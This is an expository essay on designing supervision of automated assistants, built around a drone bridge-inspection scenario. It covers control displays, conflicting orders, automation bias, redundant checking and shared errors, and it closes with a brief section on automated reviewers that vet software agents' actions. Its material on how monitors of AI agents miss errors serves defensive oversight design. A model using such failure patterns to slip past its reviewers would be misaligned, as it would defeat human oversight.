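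With this design, the operator has to look away from the drones to read the window, and an operator who is steering drone 1 by hand might not look at it for a minute. But the design also makes it harder to accept a route without thinking. The operator has to enter the route at the main controls to use it, and may notice while doing so that it crosses the railway. Entering the route does not guarantee that the operator checks it, since people can copy a wrong route accurately without noticing the mistake.

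An overlay puts advice where the operator is already looking, much like the message boxes in the helicopter associate. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a design for fighter pilots who direct several drones. When the planner proposes alternatives, the map shows one plan in blue and another in brown, so the pilot can see which drone would go to which target. Beside the map, each plan has a bar for its expected success rate and smaller bars for risk and for how well it meets the objectives. Icons turn yellow or red when something departs from the desired state, and clicking an icon opens the details.

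Pilots helped develop this display but have not yet evaluated it. It should make problems easy to notice, but a pilot in a hurry might choose the plan with the longer bar and never open the details. Overlays can also hide other information or be mistaken for facts. At the bridge, a proposed route could cover the symbol for drone 2, or the operator could mistake the proposed route for the one drone 4 is already flying. Drawing proposed routes as dashed lines and current ones as solid lines would make that mistake less likely.

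*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that monitors an electricity grid and, when a line is about to exceed its limits, searches for actions that would relieve it. It recommends actions in less than three seconds, and the system applies the one the operator confirms. The speed is meant to leave the operator more time to evaluate the recommendations, but the operator can just as well spend that time on something else, a weakness shared by approval prompts for software agents.

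One improvement is to let the operator edit a proposal as well as accept or refuse it. In *Human-Robot Interaction via a Joint-Initiative Supervised Autonomy (JISA) Framework* (Sidaoui, Daher and Asmar, 2021), a robot that is unsure of a decision asks its supervisor to approve, decline or edit it. Without the option to edit, an operator who likes most of a route must accept all of it or start again.

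The assistant could also leave one important field blank. For a route across the railway, it might fill in everything except the time of the next train, so that the operator has to look up the time before sending the order. This takes several seconds, and operators would soon do it out of habit if every order required it, so it suits only the few orders where a mistake could be serious.

None of these projects compared the three designs with the same operators, so the case for each depends mostly on reasoning about how people use screens. The bridge interface could combine them. A list of blurred photographs is not urgent and can go in a window, a warning about drone 4 belongs on the map, and a ready-made order is most useful when a train is approaching.

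### A single view for power-grid operators

When each new tool gets its own window, operators eventually have too many windows to manage. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at RTE, which runs the French high-voltage grid. RTE's control rooms had gradually added applications until operators were watching dozens of screens and had to connect and rank the alarms themselves. Marot and colleagues thought this approach had been manageable for up to about ten applications.

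Hypervision is a proposed single interface for grid operators, organised by task instead of by alarm. Each task shows the problem, its priority, the time left, the relevant background, and possible actions with their expected effects. The assistant can add tasks for problems it predicts and suggest an order for them. The operator can create, change and reorder tasks, partly to correct any bias in the automatic ranking, and remains responsible for the grid.

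For example, the forecast at 7:00 might show a possible overload in one area at about 9:00, with three actions available to correct it. It might also show a possible overload in a second area at about 8:30, where the only remedy is preventive and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide. The first problem may disappear from a later forecast, and the remedy for the second may make the first area less secure. A single view can show both decisions side by side, but the operator still has to make the trade-off.

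A weakness of the design is that if the assistant fails to create a task for a problem, the problem doesn't appear on the one screen the operator watches. The operator can add the missing task only if they still have another way to notice the problem.

Marot and colleagues did not test the design with operators. The closest later trial is of GridOptions, a tool in the control room of the grid operator TenneT. GridOptions proposes several ways to prevent overloads over the next 24 hours, and people make the decision and do the switching. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) gave all eight of the tool's users, who are senior operators, 11 small tasks. All eight finished, four without help. Their trust in such tools averaged 69.2 out of 100.

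Three of the eight operators then used GridOptions freely on a few larger tasks. They scored its usability at 91.7 out of 100 and their workload at zero. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first part, and a workload of zero suggests that the tasks were too easy to reveal much. The tool never gave poor advice during the trial. The operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, which open a drawing of the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. Skipping these steps saves time when the proposal is sound, but the drawing is where a wrong switching action would be easiest to spot.

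GridOptions is also a standalone tool, a limitation that *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) links to information overload. The three operators rated it lower for integration than for its other desirable qualities. Because the trial tested a separate window, it does not provide evidence about the single view.

According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a European project had built a single-view tool for electricity, railways and air traffic by September 2025. The project had also defined 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for evaluating such systems, but the summary contains no results from operators. LF Energy's *AINETUS* page lists the open-source successor at the "sandbox" stage. It is still unknown whether a single view leads to better decisions.

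### Showing who is in control

Any of these displays should show the operator who issued each order, what the assistant is doing now, what it has taken over and how to take that back. Drone software has begun to deal with a similar problem, in which several ground stations share one vehicle. *Multi GCS update* (Davidsastresas, 2026) proposes a design for QGroundControl, a ground-station program, in which one primary station has exclusive manual control while secondary stations can still send commands and missions.

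A symbol in the toolbar shows whether any station controls the aircraft and whether this station is the primary, a secondary or neither. A panel lists the stations in each role and has buttons to request, take or release control. If the primary has not allowed automatic takeovers, it receives a message when another station requests control.

A display should list the actual permissions, not just the intended ones. The request for control specifies the secondary stations as an unbroken range of identification numbers, so an operator who enters 200 and 254 to admit those two stations also admits the 53 numbers in between. An assistant with the number 230 could then command the drone without anybody having decided to allow it. The proposed panel warns the operator how many extra numbers the range would accept.

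An earlier version by Davidsastresas (2025) assumed that the operators were in contact and working together. People at two stations can settle a misunderstanding by talking, but the bridge assistant may have only the display for this. Its activity log might look like this:

| Time | Drone | Order | Issued by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:02:10 | 2 | Photograph bearing 5 | Operator | Done |
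| 16:03:41 | 4 | Leave the railway zone | Assistant, under the railway rule | Under way; button to take back |
| 16:03:55 | 1 | Retake pier 2 | Assistant, approved by operator | Waiting |
| 16:04:20 | 3 | Fly home | Drone 3, battery rule | Under way |

The third entry names both supervisors because "Operator" alone would hide that the assistant drafted the order, which anyone investigating a mistake would need to know. The fourth names the drone because an operator who sees it turn for home might otherwise blame the assistant.

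The operator has to be able to take a drone back from the assistant quickly. The QGroundControl developers plan an optional setting in which moving a joystick far enough takes control automatically. The operator then doesn't have to look for a button, but an accidental knock to the joystick could also take control. The designer also has to specify how long the assistant must wait before it may take over again.

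### Two orders for drone 3

An operator can still act just before the log updates, without knowing what the assistant has done. Suppose the operator has allowed the assistant to assign an idle drone to any pier still missing from the list. Drone 3 finishes its task, and at 16:10:00 the assistant assigns it to pier 4, which the operator has forgotten. The operator's map updates every two seconds and still shows drone 3 as idle, so at 16:10:01 the operator sends it home to save its battery.

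If the last command takes precedence, drone 3 flies home without photographing pier 4. The assistant may still count the pier as assigned, in which case nobody will notice the missing photograph until the engineers ask for it after dark. If the assistant detects the change, it may assign the pier again, and the operator will see the drone turn around on its way home for no obvious reason.

Locking control to one party prevents the clash but creates other problems. If the assistant holds the lock on drone 3, the system refuses the operator's order, even though the drone might be needed urgently. Drone software has long had a message for such refusals. In MAVLink, a communication protocol for drones, one standard reply to a request for control is "Already under control". If the operator holds the lock, the system refuses the assistant's order and pier 4 stays forgotten. A lock also needs a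 time limit, or a program that crashes while holding it could block the drone indefinitely.

Locks are better suited to manual steering, where two people using joysticks would interfere with each other. The QGroundControl proposal reserves only manual steering for the primary station. It would not prevent the clash over drone 3, because secondary stations may send both of the orders involved.

A third method, which databases also use, attaches a version number to the state of each drone. Every command carries the version that its sender was looking at:

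1. Drone 3 is idle, and this state is version 41.
2. At 16:10:00 the assistant sends "photograph pier 4" with the number 41. The numbers match, so the ground station accepts the order and changes the version to 42.
3. At 16:10:01 the operator sends "fly home" with the number 41. The ground station holds the order back and displays: "The assistant sent drone 3 to pier 4 one second ago. Send it home anyway?"
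4. The operator cancels or confirms. A confirmation carries the number 42, so the ground station accepts it.

The version check shows that the operator was working from an old picture, but a precedence rule is still needed to decide whose order should prevail. The rule here lets the operator insist on their order, while the assistant would have to replan.

The designer also has to decide which changes create a new version. If every battery reading created one, the version numbers would change constantly and the ground station would hold back nearly every order, so it is better to count only changes of task or control. But if each drone has its own number, the check can miss a conflict that involves two drones. Suppose the operator sends drone 3 home because drone 1 is due to photograph pier 4, but the assistant has just moved drone 1 elsewhere. Nothing about drone 3 has changed, so the order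 passes the check and no drone photographs the pier. With a single number for all four drones, the ground station would catch this, but it would also hold back many harmless orders.

If the operator needs five seconds to read the question and confirm, and the assistant revises drone 3's task every four seconds, the confirmation will always arrive with an old number. The ground station should therefore lock drone 3 against new orders from the assistant for the few seconds that the question is open.

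### Why an emergency stop skips the checks

An emergency stop should take effect regardless of its version or who holds the lock. If the interface first asked the operator to confirm the stop, a drone flying at 5 metres per second would cover 15 metres during the three seconds spent reading the question. The operator's reason for stopping the drone is also unlikely to depend on its task. An operator who sends drone 3 home relies on what the map shows about its task, but one who presses the stop has probably seen a person or a cable in its path, and a new task does not remove that danger. An unnecessary stop wastes some battery, which is less serious than the injury a delayed stop could cause.

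The stop should still create a new version. Otherwise, an order that the assistant sent just before the stop could arrive just after it and set the drone moving again. The stop signal should also bypass the assistant's program, since a fault there may be the reason for stopping.

A "stop" command should normally make a drone hover rather than switch off its motors, since hovering is usually safe. Over the railway, however, hovering would leave the drone in the path of a train, so the designer has to define a different response for that zone before take-off, such as moving to the nearest clear ground and hovering there.

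### Two pilots and two sidesticks

Airline pilots shared controls long before people and machine assistants did. On Airbus aircraft with electronic flight controls, each pilot has a small sidestick that does not move with the other pilot's. FlyByWire's *Lateral Console*, a guide for flight simulation, explains that if both pilots use their sticks at once, the computer adds the two inputs and limits the total to the full movement of one stick. If one pilot pulls fully back (+1) and the other pushes halfway forward (−0.5), the aircraft receives +0.5, which neither pilot ordered. Two green lights come on and a voice announces "DUAL INPUT".

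A pilot can take priority by holding down a button on the stick. If both pilots press it, the last to do so has priority, according to the forum discussion *A320 Dual input and side-stick priority*. A320Sim's *Sidestick Priority* describes a red arrow that lights up in front of the pilot who has lost authority and a voice that announces which side has priority. This last-command rule comes with a clear announcement, which the simple rule for drone 3 lacked.

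Combining the operator's and the assistant's inputs makes some sense for steering, where a direction between two others is at least possible, but not for tasks. If one sends drone 3 to pier 4 and the other sends it home, sending it halfway would leave it over the river with nothing to photograph.

Older designs link the two pilots' controls mechanically, so each pilot can feel the other's movements. *Dual inputs*, by France's air accident investigation authority, BEA, shows that this does not prevent conflict. On a Boeing 777 approaching Paris in 2022, both pilots operated the controls for 53 seconds. They pushed against each other so hard that the link between the pitch controls gave way for 12 seconds, during which the aircraft followed the average of their inputs. Near Sydney in 2014, opposing inputs on an ATR 72 badly damaged its tail, and a cabin crew member was injured. The Australian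 investigation authority, ATSB, pointed out that the design standard required the controls to be strong enough for dual inputs but did not cover the effect of those inputs on control of the aircraft.

One airline found about 0.4 dual inputs per 1,000 flights on its 777s and 0.44 on its Airbus fleet. The comparison is rough because BEA describes the 777 events as recorded and the Airbus events as reported. Pilots were less likely to report the events on the 777, which BEA links to the Airbus warning. At the bridge, the ground station should record every clash automatically, including the harmless ones, because an operator who receives no message won't know there was a clash to report.

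### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the BEA's 2012 final report, the speed readings became unreliable and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The pilot flying made repeated nose-up inputs, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell.

At 2:11:37 the pilot not flying said "controls to the left" and took priority. The pilot flying took priority back almost at once without announcing it. BEA could not explain this action but regarded it as a sign that the division of tasks had broken down. About two minutes later, the recorder registered simultaneous inputs from both sticks, and the pilot flying said, "go ahead you have the controls".

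By about 2:12 the aircraft was in a deep stall, and BEA thought that only a very purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered it. The simultaneous inputs came more than a minute and a half later, so they do not by themselves explain the accident. More generally, neither pilot made clear what they were trying to do, which BEA believed made the problem harder to identify and solve. The silent change of priority is the most relevant detail for a shared interface, because an assistant should never be able to take back control of a drone without an announcement.

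The report also describes two display changes that may have made matters worse. In the first, the pilot who was not flying switched the source of the speed shown to the pilot flying just before the original source recovered, which prolonged the false reading. The second involved the flight director, a pair of bars on the main flight display that show the movements the automation recommends. The bars disappeared and later returned by themselves in a different mode, which at one point called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA considered it likely that the pilot flying tried to follow the bars without noticing the mode change, and that the bars made the stall warning less believable.

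Nobody could confirm this reconstruction of what a pilot was thinking, but it supports a rule for overlays. If a proposed route disappears because the data are bad, it should not reappear with a different destination until the operator has acknowledged the change.

### Feeling the automation's commands

An operator might notice a change in what the automation is doing sooner by feeling it than by watching the screen. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested this idea in *Embodied Supervision* with a joystick that moved under the supervisor's hand.

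In one setup, a person uses a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target, and the joystick's position sets the cursor's speed. The person pushes the joystick roughly in proportion to the distance between the cursor and the target, after a short delay. An observer who knows the cursor's position *y* and the joystick command *u* can therefore estimate the target's position as *y* + *u*/*K*, where *K* is how strongly the person reacts to the distance. If *K* is 4 and the command is 8, the target is about 2 units ahead of the cursor. In a simulation, this estimate had about 30% less error than the cursor's position alone.

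In the experiment, a person played the automation, using a joystick to follow one of three targets and switching between them. Ten participants watched all three targets and pressed a key to indicate which one the person was following. In one condition they saw only the screen. In another they could also see a second joystick that moved with the first, and in the last they rested a hand on the second joystick.

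| Measure | Screen only | Joystick seen | Joystick felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the correct target (%) | 86.6 | 84.7 | 88.3 |
| Delay in choosing (seconds) | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Tracking error of the person playing the automation | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.45 |

The only significant difference between conditions was in accuracy, when feeling the joystick was compared with seeing it. The experiment therefore does not show that feeling the command is better than having no access to it. The linked joysticks were heavier, which probably worsened the tracking and made the participants' job harder, so the benefit of touch may be larger than it appears. But the participants had practised with the joystick they could feel and not with the one they could only see. Some found the visible joystick distracting, and others ignored it.

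At the bridge, touch feedback could help only with continuous steering, because an order such as "photograph pier 4" involves no hand movement. If the assistant were steering drone 1 under the deck, a motorised joystick might let the operator feel the assistant steer away from a bearing before the picture changed. The operator would still need a clear way to take over, since the two pilots of the 777 kept pushing even though they could feel each other's force.

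## Preventing errors that both supervisors miss

An activity log can show every order the operator and the assistant have given, but not a drone's mistake that neither has noticed. Catching drones' mistakes is one of the main reasons for having an assistant, and two supervisors should catch more of them than one would. But the gain can be much smaller than expected, because an operator may check less carefully when an assistant is also checking, and the two may overlook the same things.

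### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose an attentive operator misses 10% of the drones' errors and the assistant misses 20%. An error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, meaning the assistant still misses 20% of the errors the operator misses, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of all errors.

This assumes that the operator keeps checking as carefully as before. If the operator relaxes and misses 40% of errors, the pair's miss rate rises to 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%. If the operator misses 50%, the pair misses 10%, the same as the attentive operator alone, so the assistant has added no safety.

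The assistant may also miss the same errors as an attentive operator. If the operator misses 10% of errors and the assistant misses 60% of those, perhaps because dark pictures are hard for both, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% of all errors. Testing the assistant alone would still give a miss rate of 20%.

| Situation | Operator misses | Assistant misses, out of those | Pair misses |
|---|---|---|---|
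| Attentive operator, independent misses | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Attentive operator, overlapping misses | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Relaxed operator, independent misses | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Very relaxed operator, independent misses | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Slightly relaxed operator, overlapping misses | 17% | 60% | 10% |

When the misses overlap this much, the operator has to slip only from 10% to about 17% for the assistant's contribution to disappear.

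*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies a classical result, the Fréchet bounds, to two overseers judging the same claims. The rate at which both err cannot exceed the better overseer's error rate, and it cannot fall below the product of the two rates unless each overseer tends to catch what the other misses. The joint error rate is therefore between 2% and 10% for the attentive operator and the assistant, and between 8% and 20% for the assistant and the operator who misses 40%. At worst, the second pair lets through twice as many errors as the attentive operator would alone.

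The calculation also assumes that somebody corrects every error that either supervisor notices. If the assistant reports a blurred picture but the operator dismisses the message, the error goes uncorrected.

### Five ways to miss one mistake

Suppose drone 3's position reading is wrong by one span of the bridge. The drone photographs pier 5 and files the picture under pier 6. The operator could miss this for any of five reasons, which call for different remedies:

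- Complacency. The operator checks a reliable machine too seldom. The first forty labels were right, so the operator no longer compares the pictures with the map. A log would show this as skipped checks. Airports counter a similar lapse by inserting fake threats into the X-ray pictures of baggage.
- Automation bias. The operator follows the machine's advice, or its silence, in place of checking. The assistant has marked pier 6 as complete, and the operator accepts this although a "5" is visible on the pier. Researchers have tried training, on-screen prompts and making people decide first.
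- Loss of situation awareness. The operator has lost track of where drone 3 is, so nothing about the picture seems wrong. The loss often comes to light only when the operator has to take over by hand. One remedy is to leave more of the decisions to the human.
- Reduced effort in shared work, which psychologists call social loafing. The operator looks at the picture less carefully because the assistant is looking at it too. It has helped to tell people that they will receive feedback on their own performance.
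- Shared error. The operator checks the label against the map and the assistant checks it against the drone's reported position, but both depend on the same wrong reading. Trying harder does not help. A second source of position data would.

Complacency and automation bias can overlap. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in 2010 and traced them partly to how people divide their attention. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) summarises the argument that people learn from long experience with reliable automation that checking seldom reveals an error, so they check less. This habit is hard to break because it is reasonable most of the time.

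*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes an experiment that found both automation bias and difficulty taking over from automation. An aid for diagnosing faults helped people with diagnosis and with a second task. But about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis, and those with the most automation did worse when they had to return to manual control. The experimenters recommended a medium level of automation where people need to keep their manual skills. This fits Roth and Schulte's finding that pilots kept track of their drones better when they chose among several plans than when they received one.

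### What people miss when an aid is watching

To show that an aid causes missed errors, researchers have to compare people with and without it on the same events. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes such an experiment with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button at points along a route. Half had an aid that announced when to act. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

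The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of these six, and students with it missed 2.44. Failing to act because the machine gave no alert is an omission error. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Following such an instruction is a commission error.

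The aid still improved the overall score, from 83.7 to 88.7 out of 100. It helped with the many events it announced and did harm on the few it missed. Whether such an aid is worth using depends on which events it catches and which it misses. At the bridge, an assistant that catches dozens of blurred pictures would not be worth using if it made the operator miss one drone over the railway.

The students relied on the aid even though they thought it missed some events. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. According to the correlations in the report, students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often followed fewer of them, although Skitka interprets the relationship the other way round.

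Later research has found the same tendency, though its strength varies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI advice, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. If that is a relative increase, it would raise an error rate of 10% to 12.6%, a much smaller effect than in Skitka's simulator.

Stakes and expertise may partly explain why some studies find automation bias and others do not. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found bias under similar conditions found much less of it. Many of the other studies paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake.

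*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on easy identification tasks where an AI gave wrong advice. The West Point participants had about 61% lower odds of following the advice than the public did, after adjustment for trust in AI, practice scores and other factors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools but varies with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. A professional bridge operator would therefore probably do better than Skitka's students, but how much better is unknown.

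### Two people watching one machine

A colleague might notice when someone relies too much on an aid. Skitka tested this in the same simulator with 144 students, split into 48 two-person crews and 48 solo operators. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for other cockpit duties. Again, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

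Participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. The crews did not differ significantly from the solo operators. A journal version appeared in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*.

Finding no difference is weak evidence of equality, as with ALLY, but here the expected difference was large. Missing an average of 1.85 events out of six is a miss rate of 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, the crew would miss about 10%, or 0.6 events. With 48 crews and 48 individuals, a gap that large would very probably have shown up. The crew members were therefore not checking independently, although the result does not rule out a small benefit from a second person.

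Skitka did not measure how often each person looked at the instruments, so the cause is unclear. The co-pilots may have reduced their effort, been busy with arithmetic, or noticed a problem without persuading the pilot. The pilot and co-pilot also saw the same announcements from the aid, which could have misled them both.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured the checking directly. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automatic system diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. Participants could check each of 144 diagnoses against the raw data, but they also had to order chemicals and exchange coolant. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner was watching the same automation and that only the team's result counted.

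People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner each checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people working independently, each checking as much as a solo operator, would have covered about 137.

The researchers concluded that reduced effort can cancel the benefit of a second person. That conclusion is a little strong for these data, because teams covered 11% more than individuals, and the 36 participants formed only about nine teams, too few to detect a modest gain. The automation also never failed, so the experiment measured checks rather than errors caught.

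Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that people who shared the monitoring detected 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and that the combined team did no better than one person. But when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as solo operators, and the team did better than one person. This suggests that the loss comes largely from lower motivation and that designers can reduce it.

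### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

An operator might feel less inclined to leave work to a machine than to a colleague. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested this in *Lean back or lean in?* (2023). They had 42 students search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except in a small square that the student moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student uncovered and for how long.

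Half the inspectors worked alone. The others received boards that a robot arm seemed to have inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The researchers had scripted these marks to include all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the session and omit five of the last 24.

Both groups uncovered about 90% of the boards, took about the same time and said they had worked hard. But people working after the robot found 3.3 of the five unmarked defects on average, while people working alone found 4.2. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those with the robot still searched but paid less attention, an effect sometimes called "looking but not seeing".

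The finding is significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction. A difference in practice at spotting defects could also explain it. By the last part of the session, people working alone had found dozens of defects themselves, while the others had mostly seen defects already marked.

If the effect is real, it would be hard to detect from a log. The bridge ground station could record that the operator had opened every picture for ten seconds, even though the operator might have taken in very little.

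The robot was still useful. People working with it missed 34% of the five defects it left unmarked, so on average 1.7 of all 96 defects got past both, assuming the people left the robot's correct marks in place. If they had been as attentive as the people working alone, 0.8 would have got past both, about half as many. People working alone missed about 20% of the defects over the whole session, or roughly 19, more than ten times as many as people working with the robot.

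### When a second check works

Two later experiments, reported in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), give more reason for confidence in double checks. Participants searched noisy images resembling mammograms for a rare letter E. Some worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team.

In one experiment, two inspectors checked the same images, and the second could not see what the first had marked. Teams found 6.4 of nine targets in each part of the session, or 71%, against 3.6 for solo inspectors. Based on the team members' individual scores, teams would have found about 73% if the two members' misses had been independent. Knowing that somebody else would check the same image did not make team members careless.

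In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks from a supposed partner. This partner was right until the final part, then marked nothing. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds versus 8.9). Even so, a first and second inspector together found 6.1 of the nine targets in the final part, while people working alone found 3.2.

The task may explain the difference from the chemical plant. Cymek's inspectors had nothing else to do, whereas the plant operators had two other jobs and could save time by leaving the checks to a partner. In an earlier experiment that combined quality checks with other work, second inspectors put in much less effort when they could see the first inspector's results. The bridge operator's situation is closer to that one, because the operator also plans routes and answers the phone.

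Second checks also led to more false alarms. Teams whose inspectors worked without seeing each other's marks raised 3.0 false alarms on average, compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors. At the bridge, a false alarm might send a drone back for an unnecessary picture when little daylight is left.

### When both rely on the same thing

A machine assistant can miss the same errors as the human, even though it does not lose interest or leave work to its partner. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 exploded in flight, and the fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic lines, which were meant to back each other up. Similarly, a bad position reading can cause both supervisors to miss an error if they both rely on it.

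Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treated a person checking X-ray films for cancer and the computer tool assisting them as one system. They focused on whether the person and the machine fail on the same films, whereas most methods of assessing human reliability concentrate on how often the person fails.

Some evidence suggests that humans and machines make fairly different mistakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports a test in which people and four AI models tried to tell real from synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. The correlation between their errors was 0.26 to 0.34 for people and any one model, and 0.66 to 0.84 for two models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two judges were right and wrong on exactly the same images. A human and a model are therefore a more promising pair for checking each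 other's work than two models, though their errors still coincided more often than chance would predict.

Some errors get past both the operator and the assistant because the case is hard for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the lesions radiologists find difficult in mammograms are also difficult for AI. It proposes an audit that records, for each case, whether the clinician was wrong and whether the model was wrong. Separate error rates don't show how many errors both missed. If an operator misses ten errors in a hundred and an assistant misses twenty, they might have ten misses in common or none. The audit requires a reliable record of the right answers, and somebody has to repeat the audit whenever the software changes.

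### Separate data sources

The most direct way to prevent shared errors is to give the two supervisors different evidence. The bridge assistant could check a picture's label against the drone's position while the operator checks it against the number painted on the pier. In the worked figures, removing the overlap would cut the pair's misses from 6% to 2%.

Each extra source costs money and sometimes disagrees with the others when nothing is wrong. Separate sensors also do not make a hard case easier; in poor light, for example, two cameras both produce dark pictures.

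A separate source is also useless if nobody consults it. The students in Skitka's study had gauges that were always accurate, on the same screen as the aid, but still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. The bridge display should therefore put the painted number and the assistant's label side by side, so that the operator can compare them at a glance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations of an AI's advice can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the advice is easier than doing the task unaided.

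### Judging before seeing the assistant's view

The operator could also decide whether a picture is good before the assistant shows its own verdict. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures known to reduce over-reliance. In a similar arrangement in Cymek's experiment, neither inspector saw the other's marks, and those teams came close to full independence.

However, Cymek's teams did about equally well when the second inspector saw the marks. In an earlier mammography study that she reviews, detection improved only marginally and false alarms rose slightly when the second radiologist did not know the first one's diagnosis. Judging first seems most useful where the operator has other work and is strongly tempted to accept the assistant's answer.

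Judging pictures before seeing the assistant's verdict also takes time. At ten seconds each, 240 pictures would take the operator 40 minutes. The operator might judge only the pictures of bearings this way and see the assistant's verdict immediately for the rest. The assistant should never delay a warning about a train to get the operator's opinion first.

### Assigned watch areas and individual feedback

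If people put in less effort because nobody can tell who did what, giving each supervisor a separate area might help. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, compared experienced drone operators working alone and in teams. Teams generally did better, but a single operator had the advantage when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because a team had to spend effort on coordination.

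Those teams divided the work among people rather than checking it twice. At the bridge, a strict division would remove the second check. If the operator watches for half of the errors and misses 10% of them, and the assistant watches for the other half and misses 20%, together they miss (10% + 20%) / 2 = 15%. This is worse than the relaxed operator with a full second check, at 8%, and worse than the attentive operator alone, at 10%. Even if watching a smaller area halved the operator's miss rate, the pair would still miss 12.5%.

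It would be better to give the operator named responsibility for some areas, such as the railway and pier 3, while the assistant still checks everything. After each shift, the operator could receive a report on the errors they caught and missed there, like the individual feedback that restored the team advantage in the 2018 experiment. However, participants in that experiment only expected the feedback, so it does not show whether feedback keeps working after months of reports. Operators may also object to having their mistakes counted, especially if their managers see the reports.

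### Planted faults

People miss rare errors partly because they so seldom encounter them. Airport scanners therefore insert fake threats into the pictures of real bags, so that screeners find something more often. The bridge ground station could similarly swap the labels on two pictures occasionally, keep the assistant from mentioning it, and tell the operator afterwards.

Several studies that Cymek reviews support the idea indirectly. In one, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had checked it first, but not if the first checker was less reliable. In another, inspectors who saw their partner miss defects were as careful as others, even though they had been told the partner was highly experienced. Seeing a partner's mistakes seems to affect people more than hearing about the partner's ability.

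Planted faults also show how many errors people miss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

Planted faults take time away from real ones, and the system must remove any that the operator misses. Otherwise, the engineers could receive a picture with a false label. Some faults are too dangerous to plant. A fake low-battery reading could make the operator send a drone home across the railway, and an operator who has seen several fake train warnings may hesitate at a real one.

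### Showing the assistant's known weaknesses

General warnings have had little success. In Skitka's crew experiment, neither telling participants that they must verify every instruction nor putting the word "Verify" beside each one significantly reduced their errors. Training that explained omission and commission errors did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. It had no effect on omission errors, where there is no wrong instruction for a trained person to doubt.

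Specific information about the assistant's weaknesses may be more useful, since ALLY's users checked the one kind of answer they knew to be unreliable. The bridge display could mark the kinds of pictures that the assistant judges badly, such as dark ones. The mark would prompt the operator to check a picture even when the assistant had found nothing wrong, so it might reduce the omission errors that training did not reduce.

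The operator may then check the unmarked pictures less carefully. Suppose that 30 of 100 errors are in dark pictures, where the assistant misses 15, and 70 are in bright ones, where it misses 5. If the operator misses 10% of errors in both kinds of picture, independently of the assistant, 2 errors get past both on average. If marking the dark pictures lowers the operator's miss rate on them to 5% but raises it on bright ones to 20%, the average falls to 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. If the rate on bright pictures rises to 30% instead, the average is 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25, which is worse than without the markings.

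## Supervising software agents with an automated reviewer

At the bridge, a drone can usually retake a picture that both supervisors have misjudged, while there is daylight. A software agent can delete a folder or publish private data in under a second, and the damage may be impossible to undo. The companies that make such agents therefore check many actions before they take effect.

The delegate may be a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands, or a computer-using agent, which clicks and types in ordinary programs. The assistant is an automated reviewer, a model that judges the delegate's proposed actions. The person and the reviewer work at one screen, where the delegate's actions appear in order. An authority table would show that the reviewer can veto many actions but not give its own orders.

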